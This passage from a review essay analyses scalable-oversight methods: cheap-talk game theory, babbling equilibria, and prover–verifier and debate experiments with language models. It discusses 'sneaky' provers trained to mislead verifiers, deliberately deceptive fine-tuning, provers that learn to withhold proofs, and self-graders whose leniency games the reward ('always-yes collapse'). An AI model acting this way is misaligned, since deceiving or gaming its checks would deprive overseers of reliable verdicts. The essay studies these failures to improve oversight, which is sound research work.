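The payment is the product of the two determinants. If each group contains two shared "yes" verdicts and two shared "no" verdicts, both determinants are 4 and the payment is 16. If either judge's verdict is always "yes", both determinants are zero.

The experiments used three judges with about 7 billion parameters each. The method adjusted the probabilities of their verdicts over ten rounds without retraining the models. Their majority vote was 87.0% accurate on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, compared with 78.0% for the best alternative method. On the broader MMLU test, it was 70.7% accurate, compared with 60.0%. On GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, accuracy rose only from 18.1% to 22.5%, still below the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

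The proof that the judges converge on honesty assumes that they start close to it and stay there. Chen, Zhu and colleagues call the honest equilibrium unique, but it can't be unique in the whole game. A judge whose partners all give constant verdicts earns zero whatever it says, so constant verdicts from every judge are also an equilibrium. They also argue that the judges' errors are independent because the models run separately, but models trained on similar data can still make the same mistakes.

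Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, reward the models that answer the questions. A small "expert" model estimates the probability of one model's answer, first without help and then after reading another model's answer. The second model's reward is

log P(first answer | second answer) − log P(first answer).

If reading the second answer raises the expert's estimate from 20% to 60%, the reward is log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. An answer that is the same for every question gives a rational expert no information, so its reward is zero. If everyone shares the same prior beliefs, honest answers form an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives any participant a higher average reward.

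Qiu and colleagues tested this on 37,079 questions. They first trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to give deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. Training it to prefer answers with high peer prediction scores then recovered most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert had only 135 million parameters. This worked better than asking a model with 7 billion parameters to judge the answers directly.

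The scores still depend on who else is answering. In a test with four copies of Llama and a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive copies scored worse than honest ones when they were in the minority, but better when they made up at least half of the group. The scoring was more robust to deception with a smaller expert. The theorem covers a single participant that starts to deceive, and Qiu and colleagues leave collusion as an open problem.

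### Labels that fit together

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) has a model label a set of claims as true or false. The algorithm looks for labels that the model can predict from one another. Giving every claim the same label would score well on this measure, so the algorithm also penalises contradictions, such as calling response A better than B and B better than A.

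This penalty matters more for some tasks than others. Without it, the algorithm almost always gave every item the same label when comparing the helpfulness of responses, but rarely did so on a test of common misconceptions. With the penalty, models trained on the algorithm's labels were 90.9% accurate on the misconceptions test, compared with 92.0% for models trained on correct labels.

Consistency alone can't explain this success, because reversing every preference between two responses is just as consistent. Training favors the original preferences over the reversed ones because the pretrained model already associates words such as "true" and "helpful" with their usual meanings. Those meanings are the shared language that made babbling seem absurd in the example of Sally's job application. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) also treats the pretrained model as a source of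 prior knowledge and calls the full training process semi-supervised.

That knowledge helps only with concepts that are already salient to the model. When Wen and colleagues defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, their method did no better than chance.

### Labels for some questions

Trainers often have correct answers for part of their data, and it matters which part. If they can find the answers to a random 5% of questions after the judge has given its verdicts, they can still penalise a judge that ignores the messages, because it will make mistakes in this sample about as often as elsewhere.

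This no longer works if only the easy questions have known answers. A judge could carefully check proofs in school mathematics, say "yes" to every proof in research mathematics, and still have zero training loss, because nobody can score the research questions. Whether it also checks the research proofs depends on how its training generalises, which the theorems about equilibria don't address.

Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that their method is limited by its need for known answers. They hope that training on many subjects with known answers would carry over to subjects without them, but they trained on only one set of school mathematics problems and didn't test this. For questions without trusted answers, they suggest that future verifiers could rely on signals such as consistency and convincingness. However, a judge that always gives the same verdict is also consistent, and a false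 argument can be convincing.

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) tested methods that use no labels and methods that learn from easy questions before moving to hard ones. All of them did worse when the data contained a prominent feature unrelated to the truth, similar to argument length in the table above. Combining several predictors helped with some of these features but did not solve the problem. The paper warns that earlier tests may have overstated how well these methods work because they used idealised data, and that such failures could go unnoticed in real use.

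## Does training move away from babbling?

A babbling equilibrium can exist without training ever reaching it. Economists have offered several reasons to expect people to get past babbling: they share a language, useful codes spread through a population, and lying often hurts the liar. These arguments work well when the sender and receiver have similar interests, but they are much weaker for a prover rewarded for acceptance whether or not its claim is true. Gradient training follows a similar pattern, except when the prover can send messages that it can't fake.

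### Messages that only honest senders would use

Farrell (1993), in *Meaning and Credibility in Cheap-Talk Games*, proposed a test for equilibria called neologism-proofness. A neologism is an unexpected message that the receiver can still understand because the players already share a language. The receiver should believe it if the senders it describes, and no others, would gain from being believed. An equilibrium fails the test if some sender could do better by sending a neologism that meets this condition.

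The babbling equilibrium fails in the example of Sally's job application. In that equilibrium, the firm gives her the undemanding job whatever she says, and her payoff is 0 if she has high ability and 1 if she has low ability. Suppose she says "my ability is high" and the firm believes her. Her payoff would rise from 0 to 2 if her ability is high but fall from 1 to 0 if it is low, so she has reason to say it only if it is true. The firm should therefore believe her.

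Farrell and Rabin then change one payoff, so that Sally earns 2 in the demanding job even if her ability is low. She now gains from being thought able whether or not she is, so the firm has no reason to believe her and babbling passes the test. Likewise, a prover that wants every claim accepted will say "this claim is true" whether or not it is, so the judge understands the message but has no reason to believe it.

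The test can even favour silence. In another of Farrell and Rabin's examples, Sally knows which of two tasks is worth doing. The firm can hire her for one of the tasks or make her a manager who chooses between them. If she reveals the right task, the firm hires her to do it and she earns 2. If she refuses to say, and the firm takes her refusal at face value, it makes her a manager and she earns 3, so the informative equilibrium fails the test. Debaters whose reward is the logarithm of the judge's confidence also do better on average when the judge learns less.

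Chen, Kartik and Sobel (2008), in *Selecting Cheap-Talk Equilibria*, note that every equilibrium fails in the standard example of a biased sender whenever there is more than one equilibrium outcome. In the earlier case with a bias of 0.1, the receiver chooses 0.15 after "low" and 0.65 after "high". A sender could instead say "the state is above 0.633", and a receiver who believed this would choose about 0.817. The sender prefers that to 0.65 exactly when the state is above 0.633, so the message is credible and the two-interval equilibrium fails along with babbling.

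There is some evidence that the test predicts how people behave. *Meaning and credibility in experimental cheap-talk games* (Lai and Lim, 2018) found that people in laboratory games with a common language played a fully revealing equilibrium more often when it was neologism-proof. The credibility of the new message also predicted how senders departed from equilibria. But a judge that starts training with random weights doesn't attach ordinary meanings to messages, so the argument doesn't apply to it even when the sender is honest.

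### Codes that spread by accident

Evolutionary arguments that populations move away from babbling don't assume a shared language. In a large population of senders and receivers who are all babbling, a few senders may by chance start using a rare message only when a claim is true. This doesn't lower their payoff, because receivers are ignoring the messages. Receivers who happen to respond to the message now make better decisions, so their behaviour spreads. If the senders also want good decisions, those who use the message this way do better too, and the code takes over the population.

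Blume, Kim and Sobel (1993), in *Evolutionary stability in games of communication*, proved that when the players' interests coincide, the outcomes that meet their stability condition are always efficient, which rules out babbling wherever communication would help. For games in which interests only partly coincide, they used a second stability condition, which requires a set of strategies to resist newcomers. They showed that a set meeting this condition never includes the outcome without communication.

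If senders want acceptance whatever the truth, the process stops halfway. Once receivers start accepting claims that come with the rare message, senders with false claims copy it, and the message stops being informative. Even when the conflict is milder, as in the biased-sender game, Chen, Kartik and Sobel say that evolutionary arguments are of only limited use for selecting among equilibria, because senders in different states want different things.

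### How much must lying cost?

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) adds a direct penalty for lying to the biased-sender game. In the main example, the sender reports a number between 0 and 1 and loses k times the square of the gap between its report and the true state. Kartik concentrates on equilibria in which senders in low states reveal them and senders in high states all make the highest possible claim. Senders in low states still exaggerate, but the receiver expects this and corrects for it.

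Under cheap talk, babbling is the only equilibrium once the bias reaches 1/4. With lying costs of intensity k, an uninformative equilibrium of the kind Kartik studies exists only if the bias is at least k + 1/4. If the bias is 0.3, for example, any k above 0.05 rules out such an equilibrium.

A prover is more like a sender with a bias of 1, which wants the receiver to choose 1 even when the state is 0. With that bias, senders reveal nothing unless k exceeds 0.75. Even at k = 1, where the sender cares as much about misreporting as about the receiver's decision, Kartik's equations give a cutoff of about 0.09, so senders in the lowest 9% of states reveal their state and the rest all claim that it is 1.

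If senders can stay silent at no cost, there is always an equilibrium in which they all do and the receiver ignores any report. Standard refinements exclude this equilibrium by restricting what the receiver may believe after an unexpected report, but a learned judge's beliefs may not satisfy those restrictions.

A credulous listener can have the same effect as a lying cost. Kartik shows that if the receiver takes the report at face value with probability q, this is equivalent to a lying cost with k = q/(1 − q), so a 20% chance of credulity gives k = 0.25. A sender with a modest bias then has a reason not to exaggerate too far, because a credulous receiver would choose a higher number than the sender wants. But no report can make a credulous receiver overshoot what a sender with a bias of 1 wants. That sender's best report to a credulous receiver is 1 in every state, so credulity gives it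 no reason to reveal anything.

People may dislike lying for its own sake, and Kartik cites experiments in which they reveal more information than cheap-talk theory predicts. A model has a comparable disincentive to lie only if its training creates one.

### Training as movement of two numbers

The following model is only an illustration, but it shows how shared and opposed goals affect learning. Half of all claims are true, and for each one the sender says "true" or "false". Let a be the share of its messages that are honest minus the share that are lies. It is 1 if the sender is always honest, −1 if it always lies and 0 if its messages are unrelated to the truth. Let b be the share of verdicts that follow the message minus the share that contradict it. If neither share depends on whether the claim is true or on which message the sender chose, the judge's accuracy is

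1/2 + ab/2.

Babbling is the point (0, 0), where the judge is right half the time.

Suppose first that the sender and the judge both want accurate verdicts, so both try to increase ab. The gradient of ab is b with respect to a, and a with respect to b. If both numbers start at 0.01 and the step size is 0.1, each grows by 10% per step and reaches its limit of 1 in about 49 steps. If both start at −0.01, they fall to −1 instead. The sender then always says the opposite of the truth and the judge always reverses it, so the verdicts are just as accurate. Any small disturbance leads to one of these two codes unless a and b are exactly opposite, in which case training returns to babbling. The point (0, 0) is therefore a saddle point.

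Now suppose the sender is rewarded for wrong verdicts, so its updates push ab down while the judge's updates push it up. If the messages are honest and the judge trusts them, the sender starts to lie. The judge learns to distrust the messages and then to reverse them. Honest messages now lead to wrong verdicts, so the sender goes back to telling the truth. The judge learns to trust the messages again, and the cycle repeats. With very small steps, a² + b² stays constant, so (a, b) moves in a circle around (0, 0), and the judge's accuracy averages 50% over each full circle.

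Some training methods shrink a network's weights slightly at each step, and others reward varied outputs. If such a method steadily pulls a and b towards zero, even weakly, the circle becomes a spiral that ends in babbling. When the players share a goal, the same pull only slows the escape from babbling, unless it is stronger than the learning signal.

The order of updates also matters. If opposed players update simultaneously with a step size of 0.1 and no decay, their distance from (0, 0) grows by about 0.5% per step. If they take turns, they stay on a closed loop. The messages don't become reliably useful in either case.

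At (0, 0), both gradients are zero whatever the players' goals are, because neither player can gain by changing alone. Shared goals therefore only amplify a move away from exact babbling that something else has started.

Developers could supply the disturbance by rewarding the sender for sending different messages for true and false claims, and the judge for giving different verdicts after different messages. These rewards would push a and b away from zero without specifying a direction. That is enough when the players share goals, because either direction can lead to a working code. When their goals are opposed, it might only keep them circling. A judge whose verdict depends on the message is no more accurate than one that ignores it if messages are as likely to mislead as to inform.

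### Theorems about a prover with proof

Proofs change these dynamics because the judge never gains by starting to treat a proof as evidence for the opposite answer. Anil and colleagues show this in two theorems about gradient training in the binary erasure channel. In this game, the prover is rewarded when the judge answers "yes", whatever the input, and it can either reveal the input with a message it can't fake or send an uninformative one.

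Let r₁ be the probability that the prover reveals an input of 1, and r₀ the probability that it reveals an input of 0. A verifier that has fully adapted gives "yes" a probability of 1 after proof of a 1 and 0 after proof of a 0. After the uninformative message, it gives "yes" the probability

q = (1 − r₁)/(2 − r₁ − r₀),

which is the share of uninformative messages that come from an input of 1. If the prover reveals each input half the time, q is 1/2.

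Suppose the verifier's current rule is fixed. When the input is 1, proof reduces the prover's loss from −log q to zero. If we use natural logarithms and add the losses for the two inputs, the gradient of the prover's loss with respect to r₁ is log q, or about −0.69. This is negative, so gradient descent increases r₁, and the prover reveals 1s more often.

If the prover accounts for the verifier's response, the gradient has a second term. When the prover reveals more 1s, fewer of its uninformative messages come from an input of 1, so those messages become weaker evidence of a 1 and the verifier lowers q. Raising r₁ by 0.01 lowers q by about 0.005, or 1% of its value, which adds about 0.01 to the loss. The second term is therefore +1, which brings the total gradient to about +0.31, and gradient descent now reduces r₁.

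If the verifier is certain after seeing proof of a 0, the prover's loss is infinite whenever it reveals a 0. Anil and colleagues avoid this by adding an entropy regularisation penalty, which stops the verifier from becoming completely certain. The table shows the gradients at the same starting point with a small penalty of 0.05.

| How the prover calculates its gradient | Revealing more 1s | Revealing more 0s |
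|---|---|---|
| Takes the verifier's rule as given | −0.65 | +2.40 |
| Foresees the verifier's response | +0.26 | +1.49 |

Both provers learn to hide 0s, but only the first learns to reveal 1s. The first prover ends up proving every 1, and the verifier learns to answer "yes" only after that proof (Theorem 4). Hiding 0s doesn't help this prover, because the verifier learns that a missing proof means 0, much as in unraveling. The second prover, which foresees the verifier's response, ends up sending the uninformative message whatever the input (Theorem 5).

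The difference also holds at other starting points. Let x = (1 − r₀)/(1 − r₁). Without the penalty, the gradient for revealing 1s is −log(1 + x) if the prover takes the verifier as given and x − log(1 + x) if it foresees the verifier's response. When x is positive, 0 < log(1 + x) < x, so the first gradient is negative and the second is positive. The same reasoning works with the penalty.

The opposite results of Theorems 4 and 5 come entirely from whether the prover's gradient includes the verifier's response. Relative learning speed doesn't explain the difference, because the proof of Theorem 4 assumes that the verifier learns much faster than the prover, and the calculation behind Theorem 5 uses the same fully adapted verifier.

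A more sophisticated prover could therefore make training worse. If it learned to anticipate how its honesty would change the verifier, it would have an incentive to withhold proofs, even if the developers had designed its updates to ignore that effect.

Theorem 4 also assumes that the prover starts with some chance of sending each message available to it. If it never proves a 1, the verifier gets no feedback on how to treat such a proof. If the verifier also gives "yes" the same probability after every message, training doesn't push the prover to start sending one. A very small chance is enough in theory, but learning could then be slow in practice. Neural networks usually choose messages by giving each one a score, and the gradient on a message's score is proportional to how often the network sends it. The score of a proof sent once in a million messages therefore changes very little at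 first.

### Making the verifier anticipate the prover

If anticipation makes a prover silent, developers could have the verifier anticipate the prover instead. Hammond and Adam-Day describe such a method, in which the prover updates faster but the verifier's gradient includes the prover's response. Suppose both players are stuck in the channel game, with a silent prover and a verifier that answers "yes" half the time whatever the prover sends. An ordinary verifier gains nothing by trusting proofs, because none arrive. The gradient of a verifier that anticipates the prover also accounts for the proofs that the prover would start sending if the verifier trusted them.

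Fiez and colleagues proved in 2020 that updates of this kind converge, with high probability, to the neighbourhood of an equilibrium in which the verifier leads. The guarantee is only local, so the verifier may miss a much better strategy far from its current one.

Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA) takes less computation because it uses the prover's learning rate instead of inverting a large matrix. In effect, the verifier's update accounts for a single step of the prover's learning rather than its full response. Hammond and Adam-Day warn that LOLA may not converge. Combining it with a related method called LookAhead, in which each player calculates its gradient against the other's predicted next move, gives local convergence to stable fixed points.

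A method that stabilises training can also stabilise babbling if the messages are cheap talk and the players' interests conflict. In the two-number model, suppose the players have opposed goals and each uses LookAhead, predicting that the other will take a step of size s. The sender's gradient changes from −b to −b − sa, and the judge's from a to a − sb. The extra terms pull both numbers towards zero, so the players stop circling and settle into babbling. With shared goals, the extra terms have the opposite sign and speed up the escape from babbling.

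### Training small networks

Anil and colleagues trained a prover and a verifier on two simple tasks, updating them in turn with ordinary gradients. The first task was the binary erasure channel with 16 possible messages. The verifier soon learned that message 0 meant an input of 0, and after about 400 iterations it had learned to answer "yes" only to message 1.

In the second task, FindThePlus, each image was a 10 × 10 grid of red and blue squares with one plus sign, either red or blue. The prover always argued that the plus was blue. The verifier could examine only part of the image, so it relied on the prover for a location to examine. When the plus was blue, the prover learned to send its location. When the plus was red, the prover sent the location of whichever patch looked most like a blue plus, and the verifier learned to reject it.

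A verifier may reach high accuracy during training without checking anything, by relying on some feature of the prover's messages that happens to differ between true and false claims. Anil and colleagues therefore attacked each frozen verifier by training the prover for another 500 steps and by optimising messages directly.

The verifiers accepted every true claim under both attacks. On false claims, they scored 1.0 in three of the four tests and 0.99 in the fourth, where Anil and colleagues optimised the messages directly in FindThePlus. For comparison, the researchers trained other verifiers with a prover that was always trained to get them to the right answer. These verifiers also accepted every true claim but scored 0.0 on false claims under both attacks.

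The tables label these scores "precision", but they seem to be specificity, the share of false claims that the verifier rejects. The captions also use the word "specificity", and it fits the figures. Precision normally means the share of "yes" answers that are correct, which can't be zero for a verifier that accepts every true claim. If so, the verifiers trained with a cooperative prover had avoided babbling but could be fooled on every false claim.

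The results show that training can find a good protocol, but not how often it does. On the channel task, Anil and colleagues continued training until the frozen verifier passed the test, so the perfect score partly reflects when they stopped. On FindThePlus, they report the best of four runs. They also chose the point in training when the verifier was most accurate against optimised messages, because its performance fluctuated throughout.

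They used several techniques to make training faster and more consistent, and two of them directly address the risk of babbling:

- **Extra verifier updates.** On the channel task, the verifier updated five times for every prover update. Anil and colleagues found that such extra updates were especially helpful in preventing the verifier from ignoring the prover early in training. On FindThePlus, one update each was enough.
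- **Pretraining the prover.** Before the game on FindThePlus began, they trained the prover to solve the task itself for 100 steps, until it was about 80% accurate. Its first messages were then likely to contain something related to the right answer, so the verifier had a reason to pay attention. Pretraining until the prover stopped improving made the results worse.

In the two-number model, pretraining raises a above zero before the game starts, and extra verifier updates let b catch up before the prover changes its strategy. Neither would be enough by itself if the messages were cheap talk, because the prover could later learn to send the same messages for false claims. They helped here because the verifier could check the evidence once it started using the messages.

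The other techniques address different problems. For example, when the verifier's accuracy stayed high, Anil and colleagues gave the prover more updates, which helped make a nearly robust protocol fully robust. They describe all of these techniques as helpful but not essential.

### Starting with a shared language

Unlike these small networks, language models don't have to invent a code. They have already learned what "this line contains an error" means, so a judge can understand the first argument it reads. Farrell and Rabin distinguish misunderstanding from disbelief, and only disbelief can still block communication between people who share a rich language.

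A common language gets training started when the players share goals, because it puts a and b well above zero and leads the players to the ordinary meanings of words instead of a reversed code. If their goals are opposed, it changes only where they start. For example, if a and b both begin at 0.6, the judge is 68% accurate at first. The sender then gradually becomes less honest while the judge's trust keeps rising, until the messages are worthless and accuracy is 50%. Next, the sender starts to mislead a judge that still trusts it, and accuracy falls to 32% before the judge adapts. Developers who tested the system only at the start would conclude that the messages were helping.

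Developers often penalise a model during training for drifting too far from its original behaviour. This can act like a lying cost, because it makes words expensive to use in new ways. In the two-number model, suppose a penalty pulls both numbers back towards 0.6 with strength d. Opposed players no longer circle forever but settle at

a = 0.6 × (1 − 1/d)/(1 + 1/d²) and b = 0.6 × (1 + 1/d)/(1 + 1/d²).

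If d is 2, they settle at a = 0.24 and b = 0.72, and the judge is about 59% accurate. If d is 1, the messages carry no information, although the judge still tends to follow them. If d is 0.5, the judge is only about 48% accurate, because the penalty keeps it following a sender that lies slightly more often than it tells the truth. The penalty preserves useful messages only if it is stronger than the sender's incentive to mislead, and a penalty that strong also limits what the sender can learn from training.

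## What happened when judges and provers were trained together?

Several groups have trained language models as provers and judges in the same experiment. They mostly report the accuracy of the judge or the prover, but neither accuracy shows whether the judge got any information from the prover's messages. The judge may have been able to answer correctly without them, and the prover may give correct answers without explaining them.

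### How to recognise an uninformative equilibrium

An evaluation should first measure how well the judge does without the messages. Carro and colleagues recorded each judge's answer before and after a debate, which works for untrained judges. But a judge trained with a prover may do badly on an empty transcript only because it has never seen one. A fairer comparison is with a second judge trained for equally long, either alone or with a prover that sends random messages.

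Researchers can also shuffle the messages, so that the judge reads each claim alongside messages written for a different one. The messages keep their style and length but no longer address the claim being judged. If the judge is just as accurate with shuffled messages, it wasn't using what the original messages said about the claim.

A drop in accuracy after shuffling explanations among claims doesn't prove that the judge checks them. Suppose a prover writes longer explanations for true claims. The judge can learn to accept long explanations, and it will make mistakes when those explanations are attached to other claims. Shuffling only among claims with the same answer reveals this reliance on length. True claims still come with long explanations, so this judge stays accurate, whereas a judge that checks proofs would reject a proof of a different claim.

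Anil and colleagues used a more demanding test on their small networks, in which they froze the judge and kept training the prover to get false claims accepted. The prover can make any explanation longer, but it can't produce a valid proof of a false claim. Training a new judge on the same messages can also show whether they contain information that the first judge ignored.

The table gives the accuracy each test would find if half of the claims were true and the judge couldn't tell which ones unaided.

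| What is happening | Messages as sent | Shuffled among all claims | Shuffled among claims with the same answer | Prover retrained against frozen judge | New judge trained on the messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Babbling | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Judge ignores honest messages | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Judge relies on a giveaway | 100% | 50% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Judge checks proofs | 100% | 50% | 50% | 100% | 100% |

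A judge that trusted the prover's unsupported claims would get the same results as one that relied on a giveaway. The retraining test also depends on how strong the new prover is. If the new prover fails, either the judge is sound or the prover is weak, so it helps to confirm that the same training can produce a prover that defeats a worse judge.

Accuracy is a poor measure when the prover's own success rate changes during training. The Matthews correlation coefficient, which Kenton and colleagues used with a frozen judge, would suit joint training better. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. In the earlier example, the judge that rejected most correct solutions was right only 42.5% of the time, but its coefficient is about 0.19. A judge that accepted everything would have been right more often but would score 0.

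### Comparisons with a random prover and a lone verifier

Hammond and Adam-Day used both kinds of comparison. In their first experiment, the verifier had to decide whether two graphs, each a network of about ten points, were the same apart from their labels. They limited the verifier's neural network so that it couldn't always solve the problem by itself. They tried four protocols: the single-message game of Anil and colleagues, debate, a longer exchange with one prover, and a longer exchange with two provers that can't talk to each other.

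Only the longer exchange with one prover did better than the same protocol with a random prover, and its verifier learned to classify the graphs almost perfectly. Hammond and Adam-Day attribute the difference mainly to the task, which has a simple solution. The verifier picks a point in one graph and asks the prover for its counterpart in the other. The verifier can't ask questions in the single-message game, and the method is harder to learn with two provers. The other three outcomes were uninformative, but the comparison doesn't show whether the provers babbled or the verifiers failed to use the provers' messages.

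The prover made the most difference to verifiers that were too weak to do the task alone but strong enough to learn how to question the prover.

The second experiment used language models. Hammond and Adam-Day took pairs of correct Python programs and had a model insert a subtle bug into one program in each pair, typically by changing about seven characters. GPT-4o was the prover, and the weaker GPT-4o-mini was the verifier, which had to say whether a program met its specification. Every protocol did somewhat better than a verifier trained alone. The protocols with longer exchanges, whether with one prover or two, improved the most, by around 11%.

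The verifier also writes messages in those exchanges, and writing can help a language model reason even if the prover's replies are useless. Using a random or shuffled prover would separate the effect of the verifier's writing from the effect of the replies.

Hammond and Adam-Day also ran each test case ten times and counted the cases that the verifier got wrong every time. Most protocols had far fewer such cases than the lone verifier did, and the exchange with two provers had the fewest. However, the verifier faced the provers it had trained with, which is an easier test than facing a new prover trained to fool it.

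### Judges that give the same verdict every time

The lone verifier in the code experiment was a weak baseline. Hammond and Adam-Day trained their models by expert iteration, which here meant fine-tuning them on transcripts where the verifier guessed correctly. Both the lone verifier and the one in debate accepted few programs at the start, and this training made the problem worse.

Suppose a verifier accepts 30% of correct programs and 10% of buggy ones, and half of all programs are correct. Then 75% of its correct verdicts are rejections. If it can't tell which programs are buggy and learns the more common verdict from these examples, it will reject everything.

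Hammond and Adam-Day fixed this by replacing the verifier's guess with the true label in some transcripts. Acceptance rates no longer collapsed, and all the protocols had fewer cases that the verifier always got wrong. The lone verifier became much more accurate, while the average accuracy of each protocol rose or fell only slightly. The original 11% advantage was therefore at least partly due to poor training of the baseline, the lone verifier.

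*RL Tango* (2025) describes a similar collapse in a system where a generator solves mathematics problems and a verifier judges each step. Most of the generator's early solutions were wrong, so the verifier quickly learned to label every solution incorrect. The paper calls this "trivial but locally stable". It is stable partly because training compares several verdicts on the same solution and reinforces the better ones. If every verdict is "incorrect", they all earn the same reward, apart from differences due to formatting, and the verifier has nothing to learn from.

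The verifier was ignoring solutions that contained evidence of whether they were correct, so this collapse was neither babbling nor an equilibrium, though training can still get stuck in it. Giving extra weight to verdicts on the rarer kind of solution, initially the correct ones, prevented the collapse.

With that change, the jointly trained generator averaged 46.1% on five sets of competition problems, compared with 37.0% for one trained only on whether its answers were right. The verifier also did better than others of similar size on a separate set of solutions with annotated errors, which suggests that it hadn't just learned patterns specific to its own generator. In a smaller experiment on joining the last letters of several words, the generator did worse with a frozen, inaccurate verifier than with no verifier. It did best when both models kept learning.

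But the generator in *RL Tango* had little to gain from fooling the verifier, because most of its reward came from correct answers. In the main version, the weight on the verifier's feedback started at 10% and shrank to 0.1%. The paper is therefore evidence about players that mostly share a goal.

When a single model plays both roles, it can collapse in the opposite direction, which Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) call "always-yes collapse". In *Soft-SVeRL*, they trained a model to follow instructions and had it grade its own responses against a checklist. Over 400 steps, its rewards rose, but its score on IFEval, which tests compliance with exact rules, fell from 73.9% to 55.1%. Without that test, the model would have seemed to be improving. Because the same weights wrote and graded the responses, training could raise the reward by making the grading more lenient.

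To stabilise training, they also had the model practise grading on labelled examples and on its own recent responses, had it vote several times on each item, and penalised it for approving items in responses that had failed overall. The best version reached 77.0% after 100 steps. In a separate run, with a frozen copy of the original model as the grader, the score was still 73.8% after 200 steps. Larger frozen graders from outside did better than either, bringing the score to 84% or 85% after 500 steps. Joint training made this grader more useful than its frozen original, but didn't make up for starting with a weak grader.

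*Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) treats solving problems and checking answers as separate objectives. It finds that rewarding a model only for checking its own answers makes it about as good at solving problems as ordinary training does. That reward gives the model no incentive to approve its own wrong answers.

### Does the verifier check the solution or recognise its author?

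Joint training is a harder test when it rewards the prover for deceiving the judge, as in the sneaky role that Kirchner and colleagues devised. Their 2024 experiments used models from the GPT-4 family and fairly easy school math problems.

In each round, Kirchner and colleagues reset both models to their original weights, retrained the verifier, and then trained the prover until the verifier scored its sneaky solutions as highly as its correct ones. The prover took longer to reach that point in later rounds, but the researchers weren't sure why. The verifier might have become harder to fool, or sharing weights with the helpful role might have held the sneaky role back.

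To find out, they froze the verifier from each round and trained separate provers only to deceive it, using three different rewards. These attacks also took longer to succeed against later verifiers. After the first round, no attack succeeded within 8,000 steps against verifiers about a hundredth of the prover's size, measured by training compute. Verifiers a thousandth of the prover's size remained vulnerable to two of the three attacks for several more rounds. The same attacks had worked on earlier verifiers, so their later failures are evidence that the verifiers really improved, at least against attackers of this strength.

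The method failed at both extremes of verifier size. With a verifier one ten-thousandth of the prover's size, training was unstable and the helpful solutions became repetitive nonsense. A verifier as large as the prover didn't become more robust from round to round, and the prover's solutions were accurate but hard to follow. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a very small verifier may be unable to check anything, and that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier like itself. They add that poorly chosen training settings could also have caused the failures.

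They also found that the verifier could score well by recognising which role had produced a solution, because helpful solutions were mostly right and sneaky ones mostly wrong. A tiny classifier could tell the two roles apart almost perfectly by the end of the first round, but it did little better than chance by the last. The verifier's accuracy in the early rounds was therefore poor evidence that it was checking the mathematics.

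This difference between the roles may explain why training went worse with the reward closest to the theorem. That reward prioritizes matching the role over being convincing, and the sneaky prover soon gave almost only wrong answers but became convincing more slowly. The classifier could distinguish the two roles throughout training, and the verifier didn't become steadily harder to fool. At the theorem's equilibrium, the sneaky prover would have copied any style that earned a higher score, but training didn't get that far. The reward that worked better pushed the prover to be convincing from the start. Kirchner and colleagues offer this explanation as a hypothesis, and they didn't tune the less successful version thoroughly.

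Human judges provided another check, because they hadn't trained with the prover and couldn't have learned its giveaways. Kirchner and colleagues gave 75 people 45 seconds to judge each solution. By the end of training, people judged the helpful prover's solutions as accurately as those from the original model, even though the trained prover solved many more problems. The evidence that sneaky solutions became harder for people to detect is much weaker. It comes from a pilot in which ten people saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue could have affected their judgements.

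### When the prover's accuracy says nothing about the verifier

In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Yegon Kim and Juho Lee tested whether a separate translator avoids the legibility tax. On 1,024 school mathematics problems, the solver was right 57.0% of the time and the translator 56.9%. A prover trained with Kim and Lee's version of the older game was right 22.3% of the time.

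The 56.9% shows that the translator preserved the solver's answers, which it did on 99.8% of test problems. A translator that babbled, copying the final answer and adding an irrelevant explanation, would have scored just as well, so the score doesn't show that the verifier learned anything.

The evidence about the verifier is more limited. The sneaky translator took longer to find convincing wrong solutions in the second round than in the first, which Kim and Lee take as a sign that the verifier had become more robust. They didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check.

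One of their examples suggests why such a test would be useful. A library lends 42 books one day and three times as many the next, and the question is how many it lends in total. After eight rounds, the faithful translation gives 126 books for the second day and then 168 as the answer, without showing the addition. The sneaky translation has the same steps up to that point but gives 126 as the answer. A verifier that can add will catch the mistake. But the two texts also have different opening phrases, and only the sneaky one puts "books" after its final answer. One example can't show that the verifier relied on such details, but shuffling solutions between problems could. If the verifier gave a solution the same score when it was attached to the wrong problem, it wouldn't be checking the mathematics.

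The comparison with the older game is also imperfect, because Kim and Lee used different models, prompts and training methods from Kirchner and colleagues. They also told the sneaky prover the right answer. Kirchner and colleagues' prover reached about 60%, compared with 80% for one trained only to be correct. Kim and Lee suggest that their 22.3% may be partly because the prover had no room to reason before writing its solution.

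They stopped training that prover in the fourth round because its sneaky solutions never caught up with the helpful ones. The verifier may have become sound by then, it may have been exploiting a giveaway, or the sneaky prover may have learned too slowly.

### Did prover–estimator debate collapse or fail to start?

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models to play prover–estimator debate. They conclude that the players exploited weaknesses in the estimator or collapsed into "non-informative equilibria", which sound much like babbling.

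The claims were answers to questions about long passages of text. Both players started as copies of a 1-billion-parameter model, and Guan and Hou also tried versions with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters. Stronger commercial models acted as the oracle and decided whether subclaims were true. The estimator learned from the oracle's labels at every step, while the prover updated only every five steps, using reinforcement learning.

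The estimator's accuracy showed no clear improvement, staying at about 60%. This is hard to interpret without a baseline, because an estimator that always leaned towards "true" would do equally well if 60% of the subclaims were true. Guan and Hou describe two systems for comparison, a model that answers directly and a conventional debate, but don't report results for either. In their sample transcript, from the 3-billion-parameter version, the estimates are close to 50% at every stage. It looks like the estimator has learned nothing from the prover, but this is only one transcript.

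The prover's behaviour is stronger evidence against an equilibrium. In the main experiment, the prover barely changed from its starting point, so it hadn't converged on babbling or anything else. Its average reward was usually negative, and Guan and Hou say that a frozen prover would probably have behaved in much the same way.

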